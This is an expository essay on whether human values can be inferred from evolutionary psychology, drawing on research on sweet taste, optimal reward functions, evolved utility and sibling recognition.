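# Can human values be reconstructed from evolutionary psychology? Evolved drives, individual reinforcers and the prediction of what people want

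## What drives, reinforcers and values are

Evolutionary psychologists study the human mind as a product of natural selection. They explain fears, appetites and attachments by asking how these traits helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. Much of what people care about, such as food, children or status, plainly affects reproduction. Some writers have therefore hoped to work out what people value from what selection would have built. Whether anyone can do this depends a good deal on what "drive", "reinforcer" and "value" mean, and biologists, psychologists and computer scientists use some of these words differently. The taste for sweetness is a convenient example for defining them because it is simple and researchers in several fields have studied it for decades.

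### Fitness, adaptation and mismatch

Natural selection happens when individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some of the inherited variants lead to more offspring than others. *Fitness* is the measure of success in this process: the expected number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves. The number is an expected one because luck intervenes, and a well-made animal can still die in a landslide. Copies that pass through relatives count as well. Biologists once reckoned only an organism's own offspring. The modern measure, inclusive fitness, goes back to the biologist William Hamilton, and Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, describe it as the organism's own reproductive success plus its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness:

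inclusive fitness = own reproduction + r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + …

Here b is the organism's effect on a relative's reproduction and r is the degree of relatedness, which is one half for a full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin. An act that leaves its doer with one fewer child and gives a full sister three more is a net gain, since three times one half is more than one.

An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments. It has to develop reliably, though it need not be present at birth, and it has to have raised fitness on average, not every time. Buss and colleagues point out that hundreds of people die of snakebite every year despite the human fear of snakes. The taste for sugar is a good candidate for an adaptation. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (Reed and McDaniel, 2006) gives the usual reasons: sugar is a source of energy the body can use quickly, and sweet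 things in nature are rarely poisonous. Ancestors who enjoyed ripe fruit and honey ate better than those who did not.

A *by-product* is a trait that comes with an adaptation without being selected for itself. Bones, for example, are white because they contain calcium, which selection favoured for its strength. The sweetness of saccharin is also a by-product. Our ancestors gained nothing from tasting a synthetic compound with no calories, but it tastes sweet because it happens to fit a receptor that evolved for sugars.

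*Mismatch* occurs when an adaptation no longer has its old effect because the environment has changed. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* gives refined sugar as an example. An appetite that once led people to seek scarce fruit now contributes to obesity and diabetes because sugar is abundant. The main ingredient in antifreeze is also sweet, but it is toxic, and Reed and McDaniel note that it accounts for a large share of fatal accidental poisonings in dogs. Selection gave animals an appetite for sugar rather than for fitness because the tongue can detect sugar. "Mismatch" therefore describes a failure only by the standard of fitness. The history of a man's appetite does not determine whether he is making a mistake by his own standards when he enjoys a doughnut.

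### From an ancestral problem to a test

The standard argument in evolutionary psychology starts with a problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly. The researcher asks what mental mechanism would have solved it, derives a property that the mechanism should have, and looks for that property in living people. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, call this forward engineering. Reverse engineering starts with the observed properties of a mechanism and infers what it was for.

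A foraging primate has to tell nourishing, safe plants from the rest without poisoning itself to find out. A sense organ tuned to sugar, with an innate urge to swallow whatever triggers it, would let it do this. If humans have such a mechanism, newborns should like sweetness before they have had much chance to learn to, and their facial expressions and sucking indicate that they do. Populations that have never encountered concentrated sugar should like it when they try it, and Reed and McDaniel report that this has happened everywhere. The liking should also grow when the body is short of fuel, and preference for sweetness does rise when less glucose is available in the blood. An animal that lives on meat could lose the mechanism with little harm. Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced the cat's lack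 of interest in sugar to a broken receptor gene, and *Cats and Carbohydrates* reports that lions have the same defect and the same indifference.

Sweetness is an easy case because everybody already knew most of the answers. The method also faces a standing objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*. Researchers use the tests of ordinary psychology, in which they show people pictures or ask them questions and record the replies. Finding the same reply in many populations does not show whether selection produced it, let alone which selection pressure did. For example, adults everywhere might like sugar merely because everyone starts life on milk, which is sweet. The objection can be answered for sugar, because newborns like it at once and kittens also drink milk but never develop a sweet tooth. Evidence this good is much harder to find for jealousy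 or ambition, so the objection is stronger there.

### Rewards and what people learn from them

A *drive* is a built-in tendency to seek or avoid a kind of thing, such as food when hungry. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that every animal must have some. Value, they reason, is not a property of objects, since the same sugar appeals to a child but not to a cat. An animal therefore cannot learn what is valuable just by observing and generalising, and if it began with no evaluations, it could never acquire any. Learning must start from a core of built-in evaluations, such as that sweet is better than acrid. The argument is persuasive, but it leaves open how large this core is, as Tooby and colleagues acknowledge. The larger it is, the more evolution, rather than experience, determines what people care about.

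Experience works through *reinforcers*, which are events that make the behaviour before them more likely to recur. A *primary reinforcer*, such as sweetness or relief from pain, works without learning. A *learned reinforcer* gets its power from being paired with another reinforcer. The jingle of an ice-cream van excites a five-year-old but not a baby, who has not learned that ice cream follows. Money is the most familiar example among adults. Learned reinforcers can have strong effects. *The dark side of emotion* reports that rats on stimulant drugs will compulsively press a lever for a cue that has merely accompanied water. Learning can also take reward away, as when a bout of sickness puts someone off a dessert for years. Because reinforcers are defined by their effect, whether something is a reinforcer depends on the creature and the time. An *idiosyncratic reinforcer* rewards one person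 but not most others.

Computer scientists who build programs that learn from reward have made these ideas exact, and neuroscientists have borrowed their terms. The *reward function* is the rule by which a brain or a program turns events into reward signals. It might give 10 for sugar on the tongue of a hungry child, 2 for the same sugar after a heavy meal, and a negative number for something bitter. The *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, s:

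V(s) = the expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The r's are the rewards at the next step, the step after that and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a cake is worth 10. The bakery door, one step from the cake, has a value of 10, the street corner before it 9, and the bus stop before that 8.1. The learner has to work out these values from experience. After each step, it adds the reward it has just received to the discounted estimate for the place it has reached, and moves its estimate for the previous place part of the way towards that sum. Over many walks, value spreads backwards from the cake to the bus stop. Tooby and colleagues describe much the same process in people, who come to value the useful steps on the way to a goal.

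The name "value function" is misleading, because a value function is not the same as a person's values. A high number for the bus stop means only that cake tends to follow. People do sometimes come to love the walk for its own sake, and one difference between theories of human values is how they explain this.

### Wanting, liking and endorsing

The brain handles wanting and liking separately, although in ordinary speech they mean nearly the same thing. *Liking* is the pleasure of having a reward. *Wanting*, as *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) uses the term, is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on behaviour. This pull, unlike the pleasure, depends on the chemical messenger dopamine. The original evidence came from rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine. They would not eat of their own accord, yet they still licked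 their lips when sugar reached their mouths. In addiction, the pull of the drug grows while the pleasure stays level or fades. Robinson and Berridge put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from a conscious desire with a stated aim, such as the desire to see Rome. It can influence people even when they are unaware of it. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) counts learning as another separable part of reward, and a value function belongs roughly to that part.

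*Endorsing* a wish means being content, on reflection, to have it and to act on it. People can have wishes they don't endorse. Robinson and Berridge come close to this distinction when they describe addicts whose urges persist despite a "sincere desire to quit". A dieter who smells a bakery may crave cake and would enjoy it, but wishes the craving would go away. A man teaching himself to drink coffee without sugar endorses the wish for unsweetened coffee long before he likes the taste.

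A *preference* is a disposition to choose one option over another. It can rest on pleasure, a passing cue or a considered judgement, and some preferences may not exist until the moment of choice. A person's *values* are what they care about for its own sake and would endorse on reflection. Writers disagree about what this endorsement is, and in particular about whether it is another product of drives and rewards or a judgement about them.

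### Three meanings of "reconstruction"

Reconstructing human values from evolutionary psychology may mean any of three separate tasks. The first is to list the drives that natural selection produced in people. The second is to predict how people in general would react to conditions they have never lived in. The third is to recover what one particular person values, which a machine would have to do to serve that person well. Having a machine infer what people value and act on it is called *value learning*. The example of sweetness shows how much these tasks differ.

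This liking is a very good candidate for a list of drives because newborns show it, its function is clear, and few people dispute the explanation.

The entry "likes sugar" is not enough to predict what happens when sugar becomes cheap. One would guess from it that everyone overeats, and the rich most of all, since they can buy whatever they like. Nettle and Scott-Phillips use this story as an example of a bad evolutionary explanation. People have mechanisms that regulate how much sugar they take in, and obesity in Western countries mainly affects the poor, especially poor women. Nettle and Scott-Phillips suggest that a better account would treat an uncertain food supply as one of the inputs to appetite and metabolism. That account is also evolutionary, so the failure does not count against evolutionary explanations in general. The prediction failed because the entry left out how the drive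 responds to circumstances. *Declining trends in sweetness of the diet in the United Kingdom* records another change that could not have been predicted from the entry: the British diet became less sweet between 2008 and 2019 while body weight generally rose.

Guesses about learning can also be wrong. The World Health Organization has advised people to make their whole diet less sweet, and such advice is based on the idea that eating sweet food makes people like sweetness more. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which 180 adults ate diets of low, ordinary or high sweetness for six months. Their liking for sweetness did not change. One of the reviewers works for the food company Cargill. The result is evidence against the theory for adults over six months, but it doesn't show what years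 of sweet food do to children.

One person's tastes are even harder to predict. Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, had twins rate a sugar solution and classed 24 per cent of the Finns and 42 per cent of the British as people who dislike sweetness. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because the twins tasted only one strength of solution and the British were on average more than thirty years older. Even so, a drive common to the species is a poor guide to what a particular adult likes. Differences in genes accounted for 30 to 48 per cent of the variation in liking, and the rest came from experiences that twins do not share and from measurement error. Psychologists call the part of people's ratings on which they agree *shared taste*, and the stable part peculiar to each person *private taste*. A list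 of drives common to everyone can describe only shared taste.

Even knowing how much a woman likes sugar would reveal little about what she eats. In the twin study, liking for the solution correlated at only 0.11 to 0.13 with how often people ate sugary, low-fat foods, which leaves more than 98 per cent of the variation unexplained. What she eats, in turn, is not enough to establish what she values. Of two guests who turn down dessert, one may dislike sweet things, while the other loves them but has given them up for Lent. Conversely, a man who has baked his wife's birthday cake for thirty years may know exactly what she wants, and why it matters to her, without any theory of drives.

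There are four competing views on how far evolved drives can explain human values. *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* takes the most hopeful view, that human values are whatever the great majority of people agree on because they share the same adaptations, even if that agreement ranks only some outcomes. A second view traces values to the reward function that genes build into the brain, so that working out this function would explain where most human concerns come from. A third view gives most weight to each person's own history of reward, in which a few simple built-in reinforcers start the learning and chance events in that person's life determine what they end up caring about. Sceptics reply that evolution can explain why people have values without supplying the values themselves. They can draw on Schulz (2025), who argues in *Intraspecific economics* that belonging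 to the same species does not by itself show that people's preferences have a similar structure.

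## Why evolved drives do not aim at reproduction

Natural selection favours traits that leave more copies of genes, yet hardly anybody wants to leave copies of genes. People want food, friends, sex, children and the respect of their neighbours. These wants are not simply different forms of a desire to reproduce, so a theorist cannot work out what people value just by calculating what would give them the most descendants. Most people who disagree about how far evolution explains human values accept roughly the same explanation of why evolved drives do not aim at reproduction.

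### Rewards that went with fitness

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a creature that cares only about its inclusive fitness. Such a creature is possible in principle. It would not need hunger, because it would know that it had to eat to survive and leave descendants. It would give up sweets as soon as they did more harm than good, and it would have no interest in sex with contraception. It would not need curiosity as a separate drive either, because if exploring for no particular reason had tended to increase fitness, it could know this and explore.

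Evolution did not produce a drive aimed at reproduction, partly because no animal could have known enough to act on it. An ape that eats sugary fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter because of the fat, mates in spring and has young in summer. No ape can follow this chain. Even humans have had the idea of natural selection for less than two centuries, and inclusive fitness is a more recent idea. But the ape tastes the sweetness at once. If its brain treats sweetness as a reward, it only has to learn how to get more fruit, and it will tend to leave descendants without having any notion of them. In Yudkowsky's account, good reward signals come soon after the behaviour and are only distantly connected to reproduction.

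The other reason is that animals learned from rewards for many millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get the things that already rewarded them. Selection could not replace all those rewards with a single explicit aim, because that would have meant rebuilding the brain from scratch, and selection works by small changes to what is already there. Yudkowsky calls the outcome "a thousand shards of desire". People now pursue chocolate, sex with birth control and recordings of Bach whether or not these lead to children.

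This argument from plausibility depends on a learner with stand-in rewards leaving more descendants than one rewarded for reproduction itself. That is not obvious, because a reward that matches the real goal exactly sounds better than one that matches it roughly.

### Searching for the best reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found a way to test the idea on a computer, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. Their method keeps fitness and reward apart. A simulated learner starts life with a fixed reward function, r. It lives in an environment drawn at random from some range, learns from its rewards, and leaves behind a life history, h. The experimenters then score the history with a fitness function, F, which might simply count meals. The learner never has access to this score.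 The optimal reward function is the one whose learner has the highest expected fitness:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

The average is over both the environments and the chance events in each life. One candidate reward function rewards the learner for fitness itself, so the optimal function must do at least as well as that one. The experiments tested whether it does better, and by how much.

In the first of them, the learner lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and a meal keeps hunger away for a single step. Drinking adds no fitness, but the learner cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of one in ten at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Many of them beat the best function based on hunger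 alone, and all of these also penalised thirst, so avoiding thirst had become a drive of its own. The best penalty was 0.04, on a reward scale from −1 to 1. When freedom from thirst was too rewarding, the learner stayed well watered but ate too little.

The second experiment, in a grid with two boxes, led to something like play. A closed box normally contained food, which escaped unless the learner ate it in the step after opening the box. An open box shut again by chance after ten steps on average. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues compared 54,000 reward functions, averaging over 200 sampled environments. The best one here favoured opening boxes as well as eating. A hungry learner lost 0.05 in reward at most steps but only 0.01 when it had just opened a box. Learners with this function spent the foodless half of their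 lives opening boxes, and when the food came they already knew where to go. They also ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, while learners rewarded only for eating mostly stayed beside one. Some other functions made the boxes so attractive that the learners hardly ate.

The third experiment shows how badly a direct reward for fitness can do. It takes place in three short dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the learner eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two, and the learner cannot see it until it gets there. The learner plans with a model built from its own experience. The model predicts only from what the learner senses at the moment, which is not enough information, so it keeps predicting worms where the learner found them before. Over 10,000 steps, a learner rewarded only for eating ate 1.086 worms on average, while one that moved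 at random ate 60.51. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the learner had not done recently, and a learner using it ate 408.70 worms.

Only eating counted towards fitness in that world, yet the best reward function put most of its weight on novelty. The two weights are not strictly comparable, since the learner can be rewarded for novelty at every step but for eating only at meals. Still, anyone who tried to deduce the learner's motives from the fitness function would have missed novelty.

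These results depend on the learners' limitations. Singh and colleagues point out that with enough time, a stable world and a learning method guaranteed to find the best behaviour, a simple reward for fitness would eventually produce the fittest behaviour. They quote a parallel result from economics: for an agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world, wanting as many descendants as possible would do strictly better than valuing food or sex for its own sake. Rewarding fitness directly does worse when life is short, when the learner cannot sense what matters, or when its picture of the world is wrong, and all three conditions hold for animals and people. Animals and people also lose fitness through early mistakes, even if they would eventually learn the best behaviour, because fitness depends on the whole life.

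It also explains why people do not grow out of their drives. Engineers sometimes give a program extra rewards, called "shaping rewards", that speed up its learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. Their effect fades with experience. If human drives worked like this, a sufficiently experienced adult would lose interest in food and friendship except as ways to have descendants. But the worm-eater never learns to see round corners, so it needs its taste for novelty all its life.

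Some evidence from real animals suggests that curiosity is built in. The psychologist Clark Hull had tried to derive all motivation from bodily needs such as hunger and from what animals learned to associate with them. Singh and colleagues list findings that do not fit this theory. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn that exploring leads to food. A learned reinforcer also loses its power unless it is paired again with the original reward, but the appeal of exploring does not fade in this way. Most psychologists concluded that curiosity is a primary reinforcer, as we would expect from the simulations.

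The simulations are less realistic in how they arrive at the reward function. The experimenters searched a long list of functions and chose the best one, whereas natural selection has no such list and may never reach the best function. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) does not use a search like this. Its simulated creatures gain energy by eating and lose it by moving, and those with plenty of energy are more likely to breed and less likely to die. Each creature inherits its parent's rewards with small random changes and learns from them throughout its life. Some reward functions spread because the creatures that have them produce more young, without anyone scoring the functions.

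After 300 to 400 generations, food was rewarding to nearly every creature in all five runs. Movement uses energy, and in three runs it became mildly unpleasant, as one would expect, but in the other two it became strongly rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this reward gets newborns moving before they have found any food, although it wastes adults' energy. When they added a poisonous food that drained energy, the creatures in most runs evolved to find it rewarding, though less so than ordinary food. Where food was very easy to get, the rewards hardly evolved.

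These creatures are far simpler than any animal, but someone who knew exactly how they gained and lost energy could have predicted that they would like food and would still often have been wrong about what else they liked. A theorist who wants to list human drives has a harder task, because the ancestral environment must be guessed at too. The method should be most reliable for the few drives that mattered most to survival, and everybody already knows about those.

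### A taste in place of knowledge

Economists represent what someone wants by a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, and they usually assume that people choose the option with the highest expected number. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, asks how having one would help an animal. Suppose the animal faces a row of slot machines whose odds it does not know. Fixed instructions about which machine to play will fail as soon as the machines change. An animal that can score its results and follows a simple rule of thumb based on the scores adapts quickly and needs no beliefs about probabilities.

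Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson passes over relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different in light of them. For instance, a collection of special-purpose mechanisms might produce sensible choices without any general score. Robson's argument also does not explain why anyone would care about food for its own sake, because the utility in it comes from the rate at which an individual can expect to produce offspring.

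Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, try to fill the gap. They write about selection as if it were a designer, whom they call Nature, choosing a utility function for each individual. This is a metaphor for the long-run result of competition between people with different inherited tastes. Fitness, y, depends on the individual's action, x, and on the state of the world, σ:

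y = φ(x, σ)

Neither Nature nor the individual observes σ, but each has a signal about it, and the best action depends on both signals. Nature's signal, s, represents what stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as fatty food being a good source of energy. The individual's signal, t, represents local information, such as where the prey is today.

If individuals knew s, they could simply maximise their expected fitness. But nobody is born with a summary of ancestral experience. Rayo and Robson give the example of mates with compatible immune systems, who have healthier children. People have no direct information about a stranger's immune system, but a compatible partner seems to smell good to them. Alternatively, people could have a built-in instruction for every possible t, in which case they would be automatons, and plainly they are not. The remaining possibility is a utility function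 that already reflects s, in a person who reasons about t. Under certain conditions, chiefly that effort has diminishing returns and that higher signals make more effort worthwhile, Rayo and Robson prove that this function leads to the best action every time:

U = y + α(x, s)

The second term is a built-in taste for the action itself. When there is only one kind of action, it is

α(x, s) = −∫₀ˣ E[φₓ(z, σ) | t(z, s)] dz

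Here φₓ is the extra fitness from a little more of the action, and t(z, s) is the local signal that would make z the best choice. The taste makes up the difference between what extra effort seems to be worth given only local information and what it is worth given all the information.

For example, let x be the effort a woman puts into gathering honey, measured from some ordinary level, and let her fitness be σx − x²/2. Here σ is the value of a unit of effort, and x²/2 is the fitness lost to effort, which grows faster as x increases. Before any evidence, σ has mean 0 and variance 1. The signals s and t each equal σ plus independent noise with variance 1. The prior expectation and the two signals are then equally reliable, so the best estimate of σ is their average, (0 + s + t)/3. Someone who has only t would estimate t/2. The best effort equals the expected value of σ, so with both signals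 it is (s + t)/3.

It follows that z is the best action when t = 3z − s. With that signal alone, the woman expects σ to be (3z − s)/2, and a little more effort seems to add (3z − s)/2 − z, or (z − s)/2. Integrating this and changing the sign gives the taste:

α = sx/2 − x²/4

Suppose that honey was reliably good for the woman's ancestors, so that s = 3, and that the local signs are neutral, so that t = 0. With s = 3, her taste is 1.5x − 0.25x². She expects σ to be 0, so she maximises −0.5x² + 1.5x − 0.25x² and chooses x = 1. This is the best action, since (3 + 0)/3 = 1, and its expected fitness is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A neighbour who cares only about fitness, and does not know s, chooses 0 and gets 0. The woman's taste does not stop her from responding to evidence. She would choose 2 if t were 3 and 0 if t were −3, and both choices would be right.

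Suppose the world changes so that honey no longer repays any extra effort, and an up-to-date value of s would be 0. Selection has not had time to alter the taste, so she still chooses 1, and her expected fitness falls to −0.5.

| Chooser, when t = 0 | Old world (s = 3): effort | Expected fitness | New world (s = 0): effort | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the old taste | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
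| Wants only fitness, does not know s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants only fitness, knows s | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Telling her about the change would make no difference, because she already expects σ to be 0 and the taste is part of what she wants, not one of her beliefs. In this model a taste replaces a piece of knowledge but, unlike knowledge, does not update when the facts change. In the old world, knowledge could even have harmed someone who had the taste. If she also learned that s was 3, she would count the same evidence twice and choose 5/3, and her expected fitness would drop from 0.5 to about 0.28.

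The model also predicts which tastes should be strong. The more reliable the ancestral evidence was, compared with what individuals could find out for themselves, the more a taste should pull them away from their own estimate of fitness. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, where polar bears frighten people more than rivers do. A bear is more dangerous per encounter, but hikers cross so many rivers that the rivers pose the greater danger overall. Our ancestors almost never had a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, but they often had good reasons to cross a river, and whether they should cross depended on the spot. It therefore makes sense for people to have a built-in fear of bears but to use their judgement about rivers. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that theorists should look for strong and stubborn feelings about things that stayed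 the same for a very long time and were dangerous to learn about first-hand.

The theorem shows that tastes can work as well as knowledge, not that they work better. Rayo and Robson accept that people may have tastes instead of inborn knowledge by historical accident. Yudkowsky's point that learning from reward came long before reasoning would explain the accident. The formula is also not unique. Because fitness itself depends on the action, one could divide the same utility function differently between offspring and honey. More generally, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well. The numbers that guide choice also need not match the pleasure that follows. *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that selection may have favoured separating them, which would help explain why people overestimate how much they will enjoy things.

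### Contraception and sweeteners

Contraception is the usual real-life example of how a drive can stop serving fitness. Sex is pleasurable whether or not conception is possible. For most of human history this hardly mattered, because sex led to children often enough. Rayo and Robson add the example of the demographic transition, the period in which incomes rose and birth rates fell. People had fewer children and bought other things, whereas people who wanted as many descendants as possible would have spent the extra money on raising more children.

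Artificial sweeteners are a similar case on a smaller scale, since a diet drink supplies the sweetness without the energy. The reward evidently comes from the taste, not from any later benefit to the body. Singh and colleagues note that animals also eagerly eat food that meets no apparent bodily need, and prefer some foods to others even when they are not hungry.

Couples who use contraception know what it does and use it for that reason, and people buy diet drinks because they contain no sugar. Neither group is mistaken about the facts, unlike a dog that drinks antifreeze without knowing what is in it. Both use their intelligence to get the reward without the consequence that once made it useful, which is what one would expect if planning developed to get existing rewards. This also fits the honey-gatherer, whose choice did not change when she learned the truth.

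Contraception usually means fewer descendants, but a sweetener may make no difference to fitness, and for someone with diabetes it may well be better than sugar. A drive can therefore lose its old effect without reducing fitness, so we cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether it is harmful, even by the standard of fitness.

Contraception is also a more complicated example than it looks, because sexual desire is not the only thing that leads people to have children. Many people want children for their own sake and look after them for decades, which sexual desire alone would not bring about. A fall in the birth rate might mean that an old drive no longer has its old effect, or that people are weighing the same drives as always and reaching a different answer because their circumstances have changed. Two writers who agree on nearly all the facts about evolution disagree about which explanation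 is right.

### Was fitness ever a target?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that humans are not fitness maximisers and that a few thought experiments are enough to show it. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food because it calculated where they were. The change would not make you less attractive to partners. A fitness maximiser would accept at once. It would also gladly die and have its atoms rearranged into a machine for spreading its genes. Most people would refuse both offers, without calculating how many grandchildren they would be likely to have. Soares agrees that people love their children, but he doubts that they care about the genes themselves. If your children could somehow live without DNA, you would presumably still love them.

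Soares concedes that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, or selection would have found it. But this applies to the ancestral world, and he expects what people want and what spreads their genes to diverge further as conditions become less like it.

Kaj Sotala thinks this way of talking starts from a false premise. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never a target that humans could have missed. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of the pale version of a gene, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, pale or dark, the pale version has a fitness of 45 and the dark version 32.5, and the pale version's share rises from 60 to 67.5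 per cent. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly he favoured it, so it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness.

The trait that natural selection favours keeps changing. In England, pale peppered moths did best until soot blackened the trees. Dark moths then did best until the air became cleaner, when pale ones did best again. Selection can even lower the average fitness of a population. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, but once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and have less energy left for fruit.

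On this view, evolution selected humans for caring about their children, feeling jealous, seeking status, making things and much else, along with some way of weighing these against one another, but never for "fitness" itself. People largely still do all of this. Sotala points out that foragers limited family size long before modern contraception, often by infanticide or neglect, and that farmers, for whom children were useful workers, had larger families. He cites a 2022 survey in which only 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. If the number of children people want has always depended on circumstances, small modern families may result from the same psychology in new circumstances.

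Sotala is right that selection has no aim, but this is not much of an objection to Soares, who also says that evolution is not the sort of thing that can want anything. Soares claims that people do not try to maximise their fitness, and Sotala accepts that too. The evidence from foragers is also weaker than it looks. One reader objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, since the mother has already borne the burden and danger of pregnancy. The same reader raised the example of sperm banks. A man can father many children by donating sperm, with almost no effort or expense, and some donors have fathered hundreds, yet hardly any men are interested. If men had a strong wish for offspring, many should want to donate, however they weighed that wish against other things. Their lack of interest suggests that selection favoured an attachment to children they know and bring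 up, which is much narrower than a wish for descendants.

Soares fears that an AI trained to be good might end up aiming at goodness no more than people aim at fitness. Sotala finds it mildly reassuring that people have kept the specific concerns that selection gave them, but he warns against putting much weight on the analogy between evolution and AI training.

The remaining dispute is over how well behaviour can be predicted from a stable set of drives. Some drives, such as the urge to breathe, fix behaviour closely, while others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave nearly everything to the person's own reasoning. Another of Sotala's readers gave the example of smallpox. For most of history nobody tried to eradicate a disease, and then within a few generations people developed vaccines, set up international campaigns and eradicated one, though no new drive had appeared. Sotala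 replied that people in the ancient world would have understood the motive and might have cheered the doctors on. That is probably true, but they could not have foreseen the campaign from their hatred of disease alone, because it also depended on discoveries that nobody had yet made.

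## The view that evolutionary psychology can say what human values are

Evolved drives do not aim at reproduction, so anyone who hopes to learn from evolution what people value has to work out the drives one by one. On the most optimistic view, evolutionary psychologists can do this, and the result would be a scientific account of human values. The best evidence for this view comes from research on how people feel about their siblings.

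### How people recognise a sibling

Helping a sibling can spread one's own genes, but having a child with a sibling is risky because the child is more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. Selection should therefore have favoured people who helped their siblings and felt no sexual attraction to them. Nobody can see genes, so the brain needs some other way to tell who is a sibling. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argued that children could not learn which signs of kinship to trust, because they would already have to know who their relatives were. Some signs must therefore be built in, and they should be ones that were reliable among foragers.

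Lieberman and colleagues predicted that people use two cues to recognize their siblings. One is seeing your own mother care for a newborn, since among foragers that baby was very probably your sibling. Only the older child can use this cue, because the younger one was not yet born when the older was a baby. For younger children they proposed a weaker cue, the number of years the two lived together before adulthood. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection* explains that this cue would have worked because forager bands often split up and came together again, but children stayed with their parents when the bands split.

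The theory predicts that years of living together will make people more generous to a sibling, and more averse to sex with one, mainly when the maternal cue is missing. Generosity and sexual aversion have little else in common, so the same pattern in both would suggest that the brain makes a single estimate of kinship and uses it for both. People's moral opposition to incest between other people should follow the same pattern as a by-product.

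Researchers cannot ethically move children between families to test this, so Lieberman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people about the families they grew up in. To measure generosity, they asked 154 people about 287 siblings, including how many favours they had done each one in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. Others rated or ranked their disgust at the idea of sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 offences, from speeding to rape, by how wrong they were. The researchers counted people as having had the maternal cue if they had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and were certain that they had the same mother. The table gives the correlation between each measure and years lived together.

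| Measure | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity to the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People who had the maternal cue felt strongly about the sibling no matter how long they had lived together. People without it took about 14 to 18 years of living together to feel as strongly. The evidence is weakest for moral opposition because that analysis could include only 74 people.

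Opposition to incest rose only with the years people had lived with a sibling of the opposite sex, and those years did not predict harsher views of offences unrelated to incest. This is evidence against the explanation that children who live together for a long time simply come from stable or traditional families, which also teach generosity and strict morals. Years of living together also predicted people's feelings about step-siblings and adoptive siblings, even though people knew these siblings were not blood relatives. This fits the idea that a drive does not change when a person learns the facts.

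Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the work on generosity in six studies in the United States, Belgium, Argentina and Dominica. The participants in Dominica came from a remote village of about 600 people and answered questions suited to the place, such as whether they would give a sibling half of what they earned from the interview or serve some of the sibling's jail sentence. The predicted pattern appeared again. One of the Californian samples has exactly the same average age as the 2007 sample, so it may include many of the same students, but the other samples are new.

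The theory fits people's conduct less well than their feelings. In *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,863 adults, of whom 13 per cent reported sexual contact with a sibling. People who felt more disgust at the idea were less likely to report such contact, but neither cue of kinship predicted it once the researchers allowed for other factors, such as abuse by a parent. The participants had volunteered online, and much of the contact took place in childhood or involved coercion, so the survey only loosely tests a theory about whom adults choose as partners.

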